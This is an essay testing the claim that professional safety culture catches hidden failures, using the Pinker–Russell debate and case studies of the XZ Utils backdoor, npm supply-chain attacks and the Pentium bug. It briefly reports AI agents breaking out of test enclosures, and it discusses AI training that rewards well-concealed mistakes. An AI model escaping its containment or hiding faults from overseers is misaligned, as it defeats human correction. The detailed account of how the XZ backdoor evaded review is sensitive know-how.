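# Does professional safety culture catch failures that appear only after deployment?

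## The claim that safety culture will catch the faults

Safety culture is a profession's shared norms and habits for finding, reporting and correcting dangers in its own work. Structural engineers check each other's load calculations, pilots report close calls, and doctors tell the drug regulator when a patient reacts badly to a new medicine. Several well-known writers on AI expect the same habits to keep advanced AI safe, and they conclude that it warrants no more worry than any other powerful technology.

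The expectation that safety culture will catch the faults is partly a claim about history, so past failures can be evidence against it. Testing finds many faults, but the most relevant cases are those where a faulty product passed every check before release. Software, medicine, finance and aviation have all had such failures. For the best documented ones, it is possible to work out who noticed first, how long that took and what happened in the meantime.

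### The optimists' case

The best-known version of the argument comes from the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, in his 2019 essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*. Pinker was responding to the fear that people will give a powerful AI a goal, such as holding the water behind a dam at a set level, and that it will flood a town in the process. He thinks this scenario is self-refuting because it requires designers gifted enough to build an all-powerful machine and foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it. He says real AI is like any other technology, in that engineers develop it in small steps, design it to satisfy many conditions at once, test it before use and keep adjusting it for safety.

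Pinker's evidence is that death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 percent, and often by 99, since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century (the figures come from his 2018 book, *Enlightenment Now*). As people came to value life more highly, governments and engineers used accident statistics to write regulations and redesign machines. Pinker explains this with a theory from Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, in which norms and institutions are feedback channels that carry information about harm to people who can act on it.

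The decline is enormous, but accident statistics count people already hurt, so they support a claim about correction after release much better than a claim about detection before it. They also cover the harms that are easiest to count. When a press crushes a worker's hand, everybody on the factory floor knows within seconds which machine did it. A 99 percent fall in deaths from such accidents is weak evidence about a drug whose harm takes two years to appear, or about a financial model that works until house prices fall everywhere. Pinker was still making his case in the autumn of 2026, when he granted in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026) that the dangers of AI are real but warned that "doomerism may be counterproductive".

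Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, compares AI safety to aviation safety. Interviewed for TIME's *Yann LeCun* while he was chief AI scientist at Meta, he mocked the idea that anyone in 1960 would have built the first transatlantic jet and put a thousand people aboard without testing it. He said airliners became safe over decades of fine tuning, through engineering too intricate for outsiders to follow. In *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, he compared worrying about superhuman AI today to worrying about turbojet safety in 1920, and predicted that AI would become safe as cars and aircraft did, by "a process of iterative refinement".

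TIME's editors pointed out in a note on LeCun's answer that the trial and error behind today's aviation safety killed thousands of passengers. That doesn't refute LeCun, but it shows the harm his method can involve. People could tolerate that harm from aircraft partly because each crash was limited in size and usually left wreckage to study.

Both men also assume that the people building AI share the culture that made aircraft safe, but LeCun has doubts about this. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that a recent string of incidents with AI agents was "totally preventable", including a July break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He blamed poor oversight and leaky test enclosures, and said many AI labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. If the incidents were preventable but happened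 anyway, they are hard to reconcile with the claim that safety culture will catch the faults. Michael I. Jordan, a machine-learning pioneer who regards superintelligence as science fiction, complained to Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that many young people at these companies do no engineering and have never worked where firms build real products "with discipline". Jordan was describing the people who worry about AI more than those who ship the models, so his remark is weaker evidence than LeCun's.

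### Russell's replies

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, debated Pinker on the Future of Life Institute podcast *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell* (2020). Russell accepted the value of safety culture but disputed Pinker's picture of it. In nuclear engineering, he said, safety culture consists of people naming the ways a design could fail, such as by asking what would happen if the molten sodium in the pipes met the water on the turbine side. He put his own warnings about AI objectives in the same category. He associated the habit of insisting that nothing bad was happening with the Communist Party committee at Chernobyl.

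Pinker agreed that engineers should anticipate failure modes, and conceded that he had perhaps overestimated the common sense of AI researchers. But he denied that a machine giving everyone tumours to study cancer is a failure mode in the ordinary engineering sense. He considered such stories exercises of imagination that draw clever people away from climate change and pandemics. Russell was closer to Pinker than this suggests, since he also thought it implausible that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity, in part because "we would probably get some early warnings of it". With hidden failures, however, the early warning is missing or people misread it.

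They differed more sharply over testing. Pinker wanted engineers to "test the living daylights out of any system" before giving it control of anything. Russell answered that engineers cannot fully test even ordinary software and hardware, and cited the Pentium, an Intel chip that went on sale with an arithmetic fault after billions of test cases. Testing AI is a bigger task still, because engineers have to check the program together with the world it acts on, and nobody can simulate the whole world in advance.

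Russell's most concrete evidence was an anecdote. LeCun had told him on Facebook that there was really no risk, because only a very stupid person would give a powerful system the wrong goal and then release it worldwide. (The French site Parlons Futur reposted an exchange in which LeCun called people who leave out the safeguards "unbelievably stupid".) Russell offered the counterexample of optimising for click-through, which means choosing what people see by how likely they are to click on it. LeCun said Facebook had stopped doing that years ago. When asked why, he said it was the incorrect objective.

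Both sides can cite this story. A company full of capable engineers released a system with the wrong objective to an enormous public, but it also recognised the mistake and changed course, which is how iterative refinement works. The anecdote doesn't include what we would need to judge whether the release or the correction matters more: how long the objective was in use, who worked out that it was wrong, and what it did to people before then.

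### When the problem stays out of sight

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, described the worry in general terms in a 2022 essay. Most technical fields advance by trying a design, seeing what goes wrong, fixing it, and trying again. Wentworth grants that this loop works well, and reasons that if it works for AI, humanity will probably be fine. The danger lies in situations where the loop breaks down, often because nobody sees what went wrong.

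He imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers respond by silencing the messages. The dashboard improves and the customers' experience doesn't. Wentworth thinks that training an AI on human approval has the same flaw, because it rewards whatever looks good to the person rating it, well-concealed mistakes included. His example of sheer slowness is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly while the damage to people built up over decades. (History is less kind to the industry than the example suggests. Doctors knew that lead was a poison, and some of them objected when the fuel went on sale in the 1920s.)

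Critics answered that Wentworth had drawn the line between working and broken loops too sharply. Feedback comes in degrees. A training method can fix some problems and conceal others, and whether the balance is good enough depends on how hard the underlying problem turns out to be. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, a reply to the essay, applies this to a difficult case: a fairly powerful AI that its makers have trained, imperfectly, to accept correction. Its author puts the chance of ruin at 25 percent from a sudden jump in the AI's abilities, 50 percent from deception or concealed problems, and 70 percent from confusion about what the makers should be aiming for. Treating the three as independent gives

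$$0.75 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 \approx 0.11$$

or about an 11 percent chance of success. The numbers are guesses, and the author presents them as such. They express a position that differs from Wentworth's all the same: careful iteration would probably fail, but nobody can know beforehand that it must.

In the discussion of *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, Wentworth answered that the evidence people gather about hard-to-observe properties usually misleads them, because they are not measuring what they think they are measuring. He allowed that market feedback can drive progress where a fair share of customers can recognise a problem themselves.

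The objection about degrees seems right, and it makes the dispute easier to test. Iteration works to the extent that someone able to recognise a fault sees it soon and with enough time left to act. These conditions vary between failures, and investigators can reconstruct them for past cases. The time limit deserves particular attention because a process that would reach a safe design on the tenth attempt doesn't help if the third failure is irreversible.

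By November 2026, some of the most careful defenders of the view that AI is a normal technology based their case more on institutions than on AI's builders. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They expect the speed at which people and organisations change to limit how quickly AI affects society. They see existing institutions as a source of stability but in need of serious reform, and aligning the models as only one defence among many. They want resilience, which they call the most neglected defence, to become central.

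This claim differs from Pinker's, since people who plan for resilience expect some faults to get through. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, had already described one such fault. A sepsis-prediction tool from the health-software company Epic did well in internal validation but then missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals.

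### What "safety culture" and "hidden failure" mean

The term "safety culture" came into use after a reactor at Chernobyl exploded in April 1986. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, used it in its report on the accident later that year to name something that investigators had found missing. In 1991 the group defined it as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" that gives safety the attention its importance deserves.

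In 1992 the group revised its account of the accident and moved much of the blame from the operators to the reactor's design. Under certain conditions the control rods, which were meant to shut the reactor down, briefly raised its power as they went in. Engineers had seen this happen at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania in 1983. People in the profession knew about the fault for more than two years, but this did not protect the crew at Chernobyl. Reformers still treat nuclear power as the model. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, reported that David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, had resigned and called for AI labs to run like nuclear plants.

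A hidden failure is any failure that the checks made before release did not show. There are three kinds, and they escape for different reasons:

- A latent defect is a fault already present in a product that does harm only when particular conditions arise. Testers miss it because they never create those conditions.
- Delayed harm appears long after exposure, or in someone other than the user. Testers miss it because they stop watching too early, or watch the wrong person.
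- An emergent failure comes from the interaction of parts, people or firms, each of which may work as intended. Testers who examine the parts one at a time will pass them all.

Accidents often combine latent defects with operating errors. The control rods at Chernobyl had a latent defect, but the explosion also required a poorly prepared experiment and a crew who had pushed the reactor into an unstable state.

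The detection route of a hidden failure is the person, practice or event that revealed it. Time to detection runs from release to the first correct identification of the fault. Time to action needs to be measured separately because, as Ignalina illustrates, somebody can correctly identify a fault years before anybody does enough about it.

### What a clean test record is worth

Some hidden failures escape for a purely arithmetical reason. Suppose a product fails in a fraction *p* of its uses, and that each use is independent of the others. The chance of *n* uses in a row without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95 percent confidence:

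$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If 3,000 independent trials produce no failures, one can be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

Passing thousands of trials is weaker assurance than it sounds. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 uses, a programme of 3,000 trials will miss it about 74 percent of the time. If ten million people then use the product once each, roughly a thousand of them will meet the fault. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes three million trials without a fault, and for many products the only place to run that many is the market. For faults this rare, testing before use and adjusting after use are no longer separate safeguards, because the first large group of users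 is also the first adequate test.

The bound also applies only to the conditions tested, and more repetitions tighten it only for those conditions. Following 3,000 patients for six months provides no information about month eighteen, and 3,000 runs with every sensor working provide none about a run with a broken one. The bound assumes independent trials as well. If every trial of a financial model draws on the same few years of prices, 3,000 trials may provide little more information than one.

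### Who gets the credit for a discovery

Even when a profession finds a hidden failure, it isn't obvious what the discovery proves. The credit might belong to individual habit, as when an engineer sees an odd result and investigates without being asked. It might belong to an institution the profession built, such as spontaneous reporting, active surveillance, independent validation or near-miss reporting. In spontaneous reporting, doctors, users or staff report suspected harm on their own initiative. Active surveillance is a planned search of records for harm, with a comparison group. Independent validation is a review by people who did not build the thing and do not gain from its approval. Near-miss schemes collect reports of events that could have caused serious harm but did not. Outsiders and luck may also deserve the credit, as when a journalist, a plaintiff's lawyer or a researcher looking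 for something else finds the failure.

The forecast for AI depends on whether past faults were caught mainly by individual habit, by institutions, or by outsiders and luck. If it was habit, any company that hires good engineers gets the protection with little extra effort. If it was institutions, somebody has to build them for AI, and the record of drug regulation or air accident investigation is encouraging only to the extent that AI acquires an equivalent. If it was outsiders and luck, past discoveries give little reason to expect that the next fault will be found in time.

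Pinker's own argument stresses norms and regulations, so it leans towards institutions. LeCun's remarks on research in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) do too. He says ideas rise through the hierarchy of industrial labs and look amazing because nobody challenges them. He values peer review, despite its faults, because "it can stop you from fooling yourself". His remarks support outside scrutiny, which is in tension with confidence in builders who check their own work.

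Many discoveries will depend on both a person who notices the fault and an institution that determines whether anyone listens. A reasonable way to divide the credit is to ask what would have happened without that person. Suppose a doctor notices a fault. If a regulator's database would have shown the same signal a month later, the doctor saved a month. If nothing else was in place to catch the fault, its discovery depended entirely on the doctor's curiosity, and the case should not be counted as a success for the system.

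### The faults nobody hears about

Famous failures are a biased sample. When a reviewer spots an error and a colleague fixes it before release, no inquiry follows and no court orders anyone to disclose documents, so the only record may be a line in a change log. A list of disasters therefore overstates how often professional checks fail, and nobody can calculate a failure rate from it because it leaves out the faults that were caught. Pinker's accident figures are better in this respect because they count good years along with bad ones, but they cover only harms that people can see.

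Some failures are also missing from the record, including faults that nobody has found yet and illnesses that no one has connected with their cause. Among the known cases, published accounts probably give outsiders somewhat too much credit, because a lone outsider who exposes a company makes a better story than an internal auditor who files a memo, and the company may prefer to keep the memo private.

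Well-documented cases can give evidence on a narrower question: once a fault has passed the pre-release checks, who finds it, how, and after how long? Selection distorts these answers too, because a fault caught within a week of release rarely becomes famous, so detection times in well-known cases will be longer than is typical.

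## The XZ Utils backdoor: malicious code in a trusted software library

Most of the faults engineers look for are accidental, but the XZ Utils backdoor was deliberate. A backdoor is hidden code that lets its owner into other people's machines. Somebody released this one in February 2024, after spending more than two years earning the right to publish releases of the library, and designed it to get past the profession's usual checks. A Microsoft engineer who didn't work in security found it 33 days later, before it had reached the stable systems that most servers run.

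### How a compression library reached the login program

Nearly all developers build their programs on libraries, which are packages of ready-made code for common jobs, and those libraries use other libraries. A program's software supply chain includes these libraries, the people who maintain them, the tools that turn source code into a working program, and the servers that distribute the result. Malicious code that enters at any of these points reaches everyone further along the chain. The attacker may be an outsider who breaks into a developer's system or, as The Intercept (2024) noted in its account of the XZ case, an insider with legitimate access.

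XZ Utils is a small set of free compression tools. Lasse Collin designed its file format, with help from others, between 2005 and 2008. It makes files about 30 percent smaller than the older gzip does, and Linux developers adopted it widely. Other programs use it through a library called liblzma.

OpenSSH, the program administrators use to log in to servers remotely, does not use the compression library liblzma directly. But Debian and several other Linux distributions (groups that assemble Linux and thousands of other programs into a complete system) had modified OpenSSH so it could notify systemd, the program that starts and supervises services. The modification relied on a library called libsystemd, which loaded liblzma, so OpenSSH on those systems ran with liblzma in its memory even though it did not need it. Arch Linux, Gentoo and NixOS had not made the modification, so their versions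 of OpenSSH never loaded liblzma.

### How Jia Tan became a maintainer

In *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), the programmer Russ Cox reconstructed the human side of the attack from mailing lists and code histories. On 29 October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a harmless first patch. More patches followed, and even in hindsight they look fine. Collin was maintaining XZ unpaid in his spare time.

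In April 2022 someone posting as "Jigar Kumar" began complaining on the mailing list that Tan's patches were taking too long, although Collin had already accepted four of them. Someone posting as "Dennis Ens" joined in. Collin replied in June that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and reminded them that XZ was an unpaid hobby project. Ens said he was sorry to hear it and suggested that Collin hand part of the work to someone else. By the end of the month Collin was calling Tan practically a co-maintainer.

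The journalist Brian Krebs later noted that many of the email addresses involved had never appeared anywhere else on the internet, even in leaked data. Cox thinks they were probably fakes, created to push Collin into giving Tan more control. By 30 December 2022, Tan could change the code directly, and in March 2023 Tan published a first release.

After that, Tan could add code without anyone's approval. Few other people could have reviewed it anyway, since Collin and Tan had made 96 percent of the project's 2,657 changes, according to a course blog at the University of Calgary. Open-source projects mostly vet people by watching what they contribute, and Tan contributed useful work for two years. The one early clue was in a different project, the libarchive library. *XZ Utils Backdoor* (Schneier, 2024), citing Ars Technica, reports that the same account replaced a libarchive function with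 a less secure one in 2021, and that nobody noticed at the time.

### Why reading the source did not reveal it

XZ's source code is in a public repository that records every change, but distributions often build a program from a release archive that the maintainer prepares. These archives normally contain some extra build files, so a difference between the archive and the repository is no cause for suspicion.

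Tan split the backdoor between the two, and on 23 February 2024 added most of it to the repository, disguised as test files. Any compression project has a folder of these, some deliberately corrupt, for checking how the software handles bad input. According to a note in the XZ folder that predated Tan's involvement, many of the files were made by hand and had no more readable source, so reviewers had good reason not to expect to understand them.

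The next day Tan published version 5.6.0. Its release archive contained an altered build script that extracted the hidden code from the test files and inserted it into liblzma. Collin (writing as Larhzu, 2024) has confirmed that Tan created and signed the archives and that the script was never in the repository. The test files were harmless without the script, and someone who read every line of the repository would have found nothing that activated these opaque files.

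The script inserted the backdoor only when someone used the standard compiler to build a Debian or RPM package (the formats the targeted distributions use) for 64-bit PCs and servers. Someone compiling XZ for personal use would usually have got a clean library. Once installed, the backdoor stayed inactive unless the program loading it was the OpenSSH server, running in its usual environment, and it could detect some debugging tools. When active, it took over a function that OpenSSH uses to check login keys. The holder of a secret key could then run any command on the machine without logging in.

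The backdoor was a deliberate latent defect. Testers may trigger an accidental fault by chance, but the attacker had chosen the conditions for this one so that testers would not meet them. A million more trial runs on a developer's own machine would therefore have added almost no assurance.

### Half a second

Andres Freund reported the backdoor on 29 March 2024 in a message to a public security mailing list, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024). He wrote that he had seen odd symptoms over several weeks on machines running Debian's development version. Remote logins were using a lot of processor time, and Valgrind, a tool that looks for memory errors, was reporting problems.

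Freund timed a login under a username that did not exist. It failed in 0.299 seconds without the backdoor and in 0.807 seconds with it. The extra half second came from a slow search through the program's internal tables of function names. When he first started the login server by hand, the delay vanished, apparently because of the backdoor's defences against analysis. He recorded the program's execution with and without the delay, found where the two diverged, and traced the difference to liblzma. At first he thought somebody had tampered with Debian's copy, but the tampering was in the official release. He stressed in the message that he was neither a security researcher nor a reverse engineer.

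Freund had reported the backdoor to Debian and a private list for the distributions' security staff on 28 March. He did not tell the XZ project because one of its maintainers seemed to be involved. Debian went back to an older version the same day. Detection therefore took 33 days from the release of 5.6.0, and action took less than a day.

The known damage was small. When the backdoor was first reported, nobody had seen the attacker use it. Red Hat announced that the backdoor had shipped in Fedora's development version and in the Fedora 40 beta. Debian stopped its build machines and rebuilt them in case the code had spread. Collin reviewed the project's history and published clean releases two months later, on 29 May.

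### Which habits failed and which helped

Code review failed even where the evidence was visible. On 28 February Tan disabled XZ's use of Landlock, a Linux feature that restricts what a program may do, by putting a small typo in the public code that checks for it. The commit history lists Collin as the committer, and Cox thinks Collin probably just missed the typo. The new test files were also a clue, because no test in version 5.6.0 used them.

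Tan had also interfered with the automated testing. Google runs a free service, OSS-Fuzz, that feeds unusual inputs to open-source programs until they break. In March 2023, Tan became the recipient of its bug reports on XZ. In July, Tan made those tests run without a feature that the backdoor later depended on. Cox allows that the July change may have been innocent.

The most instructive failure came after a check had detected a problem. On 4 March 2024, nine days after the release, Valgrind errors began to appear on Red Hat's systems, and they pointed to the exact function through which the backdoor started. Tan responded on 8 March with a decoy fix. The real fix for the errors came a day later, when Tan replaced the doctored test files. Tan said that the originals contained random data and that the new ones would be easier to reproduce, which sounds like good practice. Somebody has to interpret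 the warnings that tests produce, and the natural person to ask is the maintainer who knows the code best, but in this case that maintainer had planted the fault.

It also helped that Freund investigated a half-second delay that most people would have put up with. Because the code and the analysis tools were open, he could analyze the library without anyone's permission, and others could build on his work at once. Florian Weimer isolated the injected code, and Vegard Nossum wrote a script to detect vulnerable systems. Telling the distributions privately gave them a head start of about a day and improved the public warning. Freund (2024) acknowledged this improvement in *Re* by thanking the people who had commented on his draft.

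Cautious release schedules probably did the most to limit the damage. Debian passes new software through an "unstable" and then a "testing" version before it reaches the stable one, and XZ 5.6.0 had reached testing. The attacker's push for quick adoption suggests how much this delay mattered. Tan was emailing a Fedora developer about an update within three days of the release. On 25 March a "Hans Jansen", who had supplied groundwork for the backdoor in 2023 and has no other trace online, asked Debian to adopt version 5.6.1. Tan made the same request to Ubuntu on 28 March, the day Freund raised the alarm.

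A systemd contributor may also have helped unknowingly. On 29 February, as part of a general effort to trim unneeded dependencies, this person proposed that libsystemd stop loading liblzma. The project accepted the change on 5 March, and it would apparently have cut the backdoor off from OpenSSH once distributions adopted it. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont has speculated that the attacker rushed to act before that happened. If so, this routine change may have contributed to the mistakes that Freund noticed, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

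### Openness or luck

Security writer Bruce Schneier wrote that the world "got really lucky" because an engineer found the backdoor more or less by accident, weeks before it would have gone into Debian and Red Hat Linux. 404 Media's *The Xz Backdoor Highlights the Vulnerability of Open Source Software* said the case showed the strengths of open source as well as its weaknesses, including how much huge companies depend on volunteers.

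Without Freund, the best remaining way to find the backdoor was through Red Hat's memory-error warnings, but Tan had already dealt with them in version 5.6.1. Someone else might have investigated the slow logins, though nobody else is known to have done so in a month. Detection also depended on a flaw in the attacker's code, which searched those tables slowly enough to cause a noticeable delay. The discovery was therefore mostly luck and shouldn't count as a success for the profession's system of checks.

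The case for openness is much stronger from the moment Freund became suspicious. Because XZ was open source, he could prove his suspicion himself. With a closed product he could have measured the same delay, but he would probably have had to ask the vendor to explain it, and his question might have reached the culprit. The incident was not a fair test of the old claim that many eyes will find any bug, because the decisive part of the backdoor was missing from the source that people were most likely to read.

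The staged releases were a limited institutional success. They allowed time for someone to discover the backdoor, but that discovery was not guaranteed. A more careful attacker might have stayed undetected through every stage, and we wouldn't know if this has happened elsewhere.

### Supply-chain attacks in 2025 and 2026

Attacks on software supply chains have since become routine. Many go through npm, the public registry from which developers download JavaScript packages. Security companies now scan new packages as they appear, so finding a malicious one depends less on someone like Freund happening to look.

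Malicious code in popular packages can be caught very quickly. In September 2025 attackers used a fake website to trick a developer whose packages were among the most widely used on npm, then added code to the packages that replaced cryptocurrency addresses with similar-looking ones of their own. JFrog's *New compromised packages identified in largest npm attack in history* reported that researchers spotted the attack almost immediately because the attackers had clumsily used a well-known tool for disguising code. The attackers stole about $500. A researcher quoted by Krebs on Security (2025) said countless websites had narrowly avoided serious harm because people dealt with the attack within hours.

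A more sophisticated attack hit TanStack, a family of popular web-development libraries, on 11 May 2026. *Postmortem*, TanStack's own account (Linsley, 2026), reports that the attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes. A researcher at the security company StepSecurity reported them within 20 minutes, but TanStack's own systems had raised no alarm. According to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026), the project conceded that the attack might have gone unnoticed for far longer if the malware hadn't accidentally broken some tests.

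Twenty minutes was still too slow for some users, because the malware ran during installation and immediately stole passwords and access keys. It used these to infect other packages, eventually more than 170. OpenAI was one of the victims. Sharma's *The OpenAI-TanStack incident shows why EU AI Act deployers need supplier-incident evidence* reports that the attack reached two employees' devices and exposed a limited set of credentials. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports no evidence that anyone accessed user data or altered the company's software, but OpenAI replaced the certificates that identify its Mac applications as genuine.

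Like genuine releases, the malicious TanStack packages carried valid provenance records. A provenance record is a signed statement of which build system produced a package, and from which source code. It protects well against an impostor who publishes a fake package from somewhere else. The TanStack attacker didn't need to fake anything. The attack had three steps:

1. The attacker proposed a change to the project, and an unsafe setting caused the project's automated system to run the attacker's code with trusted access.
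2. That code planted malicious files in a shared store, which the genuine release process later loaded.
3. During the release, the malicious files took a temporary publishing credential from the build machine's memory and used it to publish the packages.

The resulting records were accurate and named the right project and release process. SLSA (2026), the project behind the main provenance standard, reviewed the attack and explained that npm's records met the standard's second level, which does not require builds to be isolated from one another. The third level does, and would have blocked this attack. But SLSA acknowledged that even perfect records show only where a package came from, not whether the code does what its makers intended.

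SLSA also pointed out that both release runs that published malicious packages had failed. An alert for packages published by failed runs would have exposed the attack within minutes. As with Valgrind and XZ, an automated test had produced a useful signal, but nobody had arranged for a person to see it and treat it as a sign of attack.

The same weakness appeared again on 28 August 2026, when Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) warned of ten malicious versions of a code-generation package, all with valid provenance. Attackers have also got around human approval. In June, they bypassed code review to plant malware in at least 32 Red Hat packages, according to Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Arghire's *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reported that in October, hackers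 used stolen credentials both to submit malicious versions of LiteLLM, a library for working with AI models, and to approve them.

Provenance checks would have made Tan's attack harder but might not have stopped it. Tan's signature on the XZ archives was genuine, but it proved only who had made them. If every release had to be built from the public repository on an isolated system, Tan would have had to put the altered build script in the repository, where others could see it. An independent rebuild from the repository would have produced a different library from the one built from Tan's archive. Either practice would have given reviewers something to find, but they would still have had to recognise it, and nearly all the project's work was done by two people, one of whom was the attacker.

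Obscure packages can escape notice for much longer. In 2025 ten little-used npm packages that stole passwords stayed available for about four months before Socket exposed them, as ITPro reported. The MALFEX campaign lasted far longer. The Hacker News' *Eight Malicious npm Packages Downloaded 40,767 Times Deliver Overlord RAT and Stealer* (2026) described the work of what seems to be a single attacker, who had been publishing packages since August 2023. Two security companies, CloudSEK and Checkmarx, exposed the campaign in October 2026, more than three years later. One package, available since July 2024, accounted for 37,419 of the downloads. (Download counts include automated copying, so they don't show how many people the malware infected.)

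Some of the MALFEX packages were already gone from npm by then, so the campaign had attracted some attention. But eSecurity Planet's *Malicious npm Packages Hit 40,000 Downloads as Advisory Gaps Persist* (2026) reported that security advisories, which many companies' scanning tools rely on, had not covered all of them. Three of the eight packages, including the one with most of the downloads, were still available when the story came out.

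## Old mistakes in heavily tested products: the Pentium, Heartbleed and the bugs AI found in 2026

Jia Tan hid the XZ backdoor by making it run only under conditions that testers would not create. An honest mistake can stay hidden just as long if very few inputs trigger it. Such mistakes have lasted months, years and in one case 27 years in products that competent people were testing the whole time.

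### Five wrong entries in the Pentium

Intel's Pentium processor, released in March 1993, divided numbers about twice as fast as the older 486 because it worked out two binary digits of the answer at a time instead of one. At each step, it looked up a guess in a table of 2,048 entries. The next step could correct a slightly wrong guess, but five entries held a 0 instead of a 2, and later steps could not correct an error that large.

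The five bad entries out of 2,048 were hard to find by testing because the chip reached them only after an unlikely run of digits, so only about one random division in nine billion went wrong. According to *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), a detailed study of the chip's circuits, the error was usually in the ninth or tenth decimal digit.

At that rate, a test of a billion random divisions would miss the fault about 89 percent of the time. By the rule of three, testers would have needed about 27 billion divisions for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one error. That was feasible once working chips existed. Gwennap's trade report from December 1994, *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?*, put the peak rate of a 100 MHz Pentium at 220 billion divisions a day, so one chip could have done 27 billion in about three hours. Checking the answers would have been harder, because a wrong quotient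 looks like a right one and testers would have had to calculate each one again by other means.

Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, was studying twin primes (pairs of prime numbers that differ by two) on several computers. As checks, his program recalculated published results and worked out each reciprocal by two methods. On 13 June 1994 one of his totals disagreed with the published value. In *Pentium FDIV flaw* (2011), Nicely recalls searching some 3,000 lines of his own code and finding a fault in his compiler, which he took to be the cause. In October a Pentium and a 486 gave different sums. Over the next 18 days he reproduced the error in other software, ruled out the circuit board, and tried a third Pentium on display in an office supply shop.

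Intel already knew about the fault from its own testing in May or June, apparently during work on a similar divider for its next processor. It corrected the design without telling customers. Nicely rang technical support on 24 October, got no useful answer, and six days later emailed a dozen journalists and programmers. The trade press had the story by 7 November. Intel had found the fault about 14 months after release and then kept quiet for roughly five more.

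Even without Nicely, the fault would have disappeared from new chips in early 1995, but the owners of the four to five million faulty ones would probably never have heard about it. Intel's testers deserve credit for eventually finding the fault, but the company reported it poorly.

The reporting also made the fault expensive. Intel first offered replacements only to customers who could show that they needed accurate division. It estimated that a typical spreadsheet user would meet an error once in 27,000 years. IBM, which sold a competing processor, estimated once in 24 days and stopped shipping Pentium computers. Gwennap called IBM's reasoning fallacious and expected the replacement programme to cost less than $10 million. After weeks of public anger, Intel offered a new chip to everyone, and in January 1995 it announced a charge of $475 million. Nicely seems to have been the only person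 who noticed the fault in ordinary use.

Russell cited the Pentium bug against Pinker on the Future of Life Institute podcast. He called it a multiplication error when it was a division error, but the slip doesn't weaken his argument.

People still disagree about what caused the Pentium bug. Intel blamed a script that dropped entries while copying a table onto the chip. *Intel's $475 million error* reports that a microscope examination of the circuit found 16 missing entries, 11 of them harmless, in a pattern that fits a mathematical mistake about where part of the table should end. Comparing the chip with the intended table would reveal a copying error, but not a mistake in the intended table, because the two would match.

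### What a proof covers and what it leaves out

Formal verification can find a mistake in the design itself. In *Formal Verification at Intel*, Harrison (2003) presented it as a remedy for the limits of testing. Engineers write a mathematical specification of what a circuit should do, then prove that the design meets it, usually with software that checks every step of the proof. For a division circuit, the specification requires the result to be the exact quotient, correctly rounded.

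A proof covers all inputs at once. At the Pentium's highest precision there are 2<sup>160</sup> possible pairs of numbers, or about 10<sup>48</sup>, so tests could try only a tiny sample. To prove the Pentium's method correct, an engineer would have to show that every guess in the table leaves a remainder small enough for later steps to handle. The proof would fail at the five bad entries, so the engineer would also know where to look.

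Intel invested heavily in these methods after 1994. By 2009 its engineers reported, in *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification*, that they had made proof the main check on the part of the Core i7 processor that carries out instructions, and had "dropped coverage driven testing entirely" for that part. The profession had learned from a failure and changed its practice, much as Pinker and LeCun would predict.

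But a proof about a chip's logic applies to a model of the chip, so it misses physical faults that the model leaves out. Some early 386 processors multiplied wrongly at certain temperatures and voltages because their layout left too little electrical margin. In 1978, some Intel memory chips made errors because their ceramic packaging contained radioactive material.

A proof also can't show that the specification describes the right behavior. For division this hardly matters, since everybody agrees on what the answer should be. Most software has no such agreed description, which is partly why its makers seldom use formal verification. Harrison, in *Floating-point verification*, found it widespread only in a few safety-critical areas of the software industry, such as avionics. Russell said that American programmers regard formal verification as "very difficult and very European".

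### Heartbleed and the many eyes

OpenSSL is a free library that encrypts traffic for much of the web. Version 1.0.1, released in March 2012, added a feature called heartbeat, in which one computer sends a short message and the other returns it to show that the connection still works. Each message includes a figure for its own length. The new code did not check that this figure was correct, so a server could send strangers passwords and encryption keys from its memory. One of OpenSSL's few developers had reviewed the code before accepting it.

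Ordinary tests did not reveal the omission because properly written programs give the correct length. To find it, a tester had to send a message with an incorrect length, or someone reading the code had to notice the omission.

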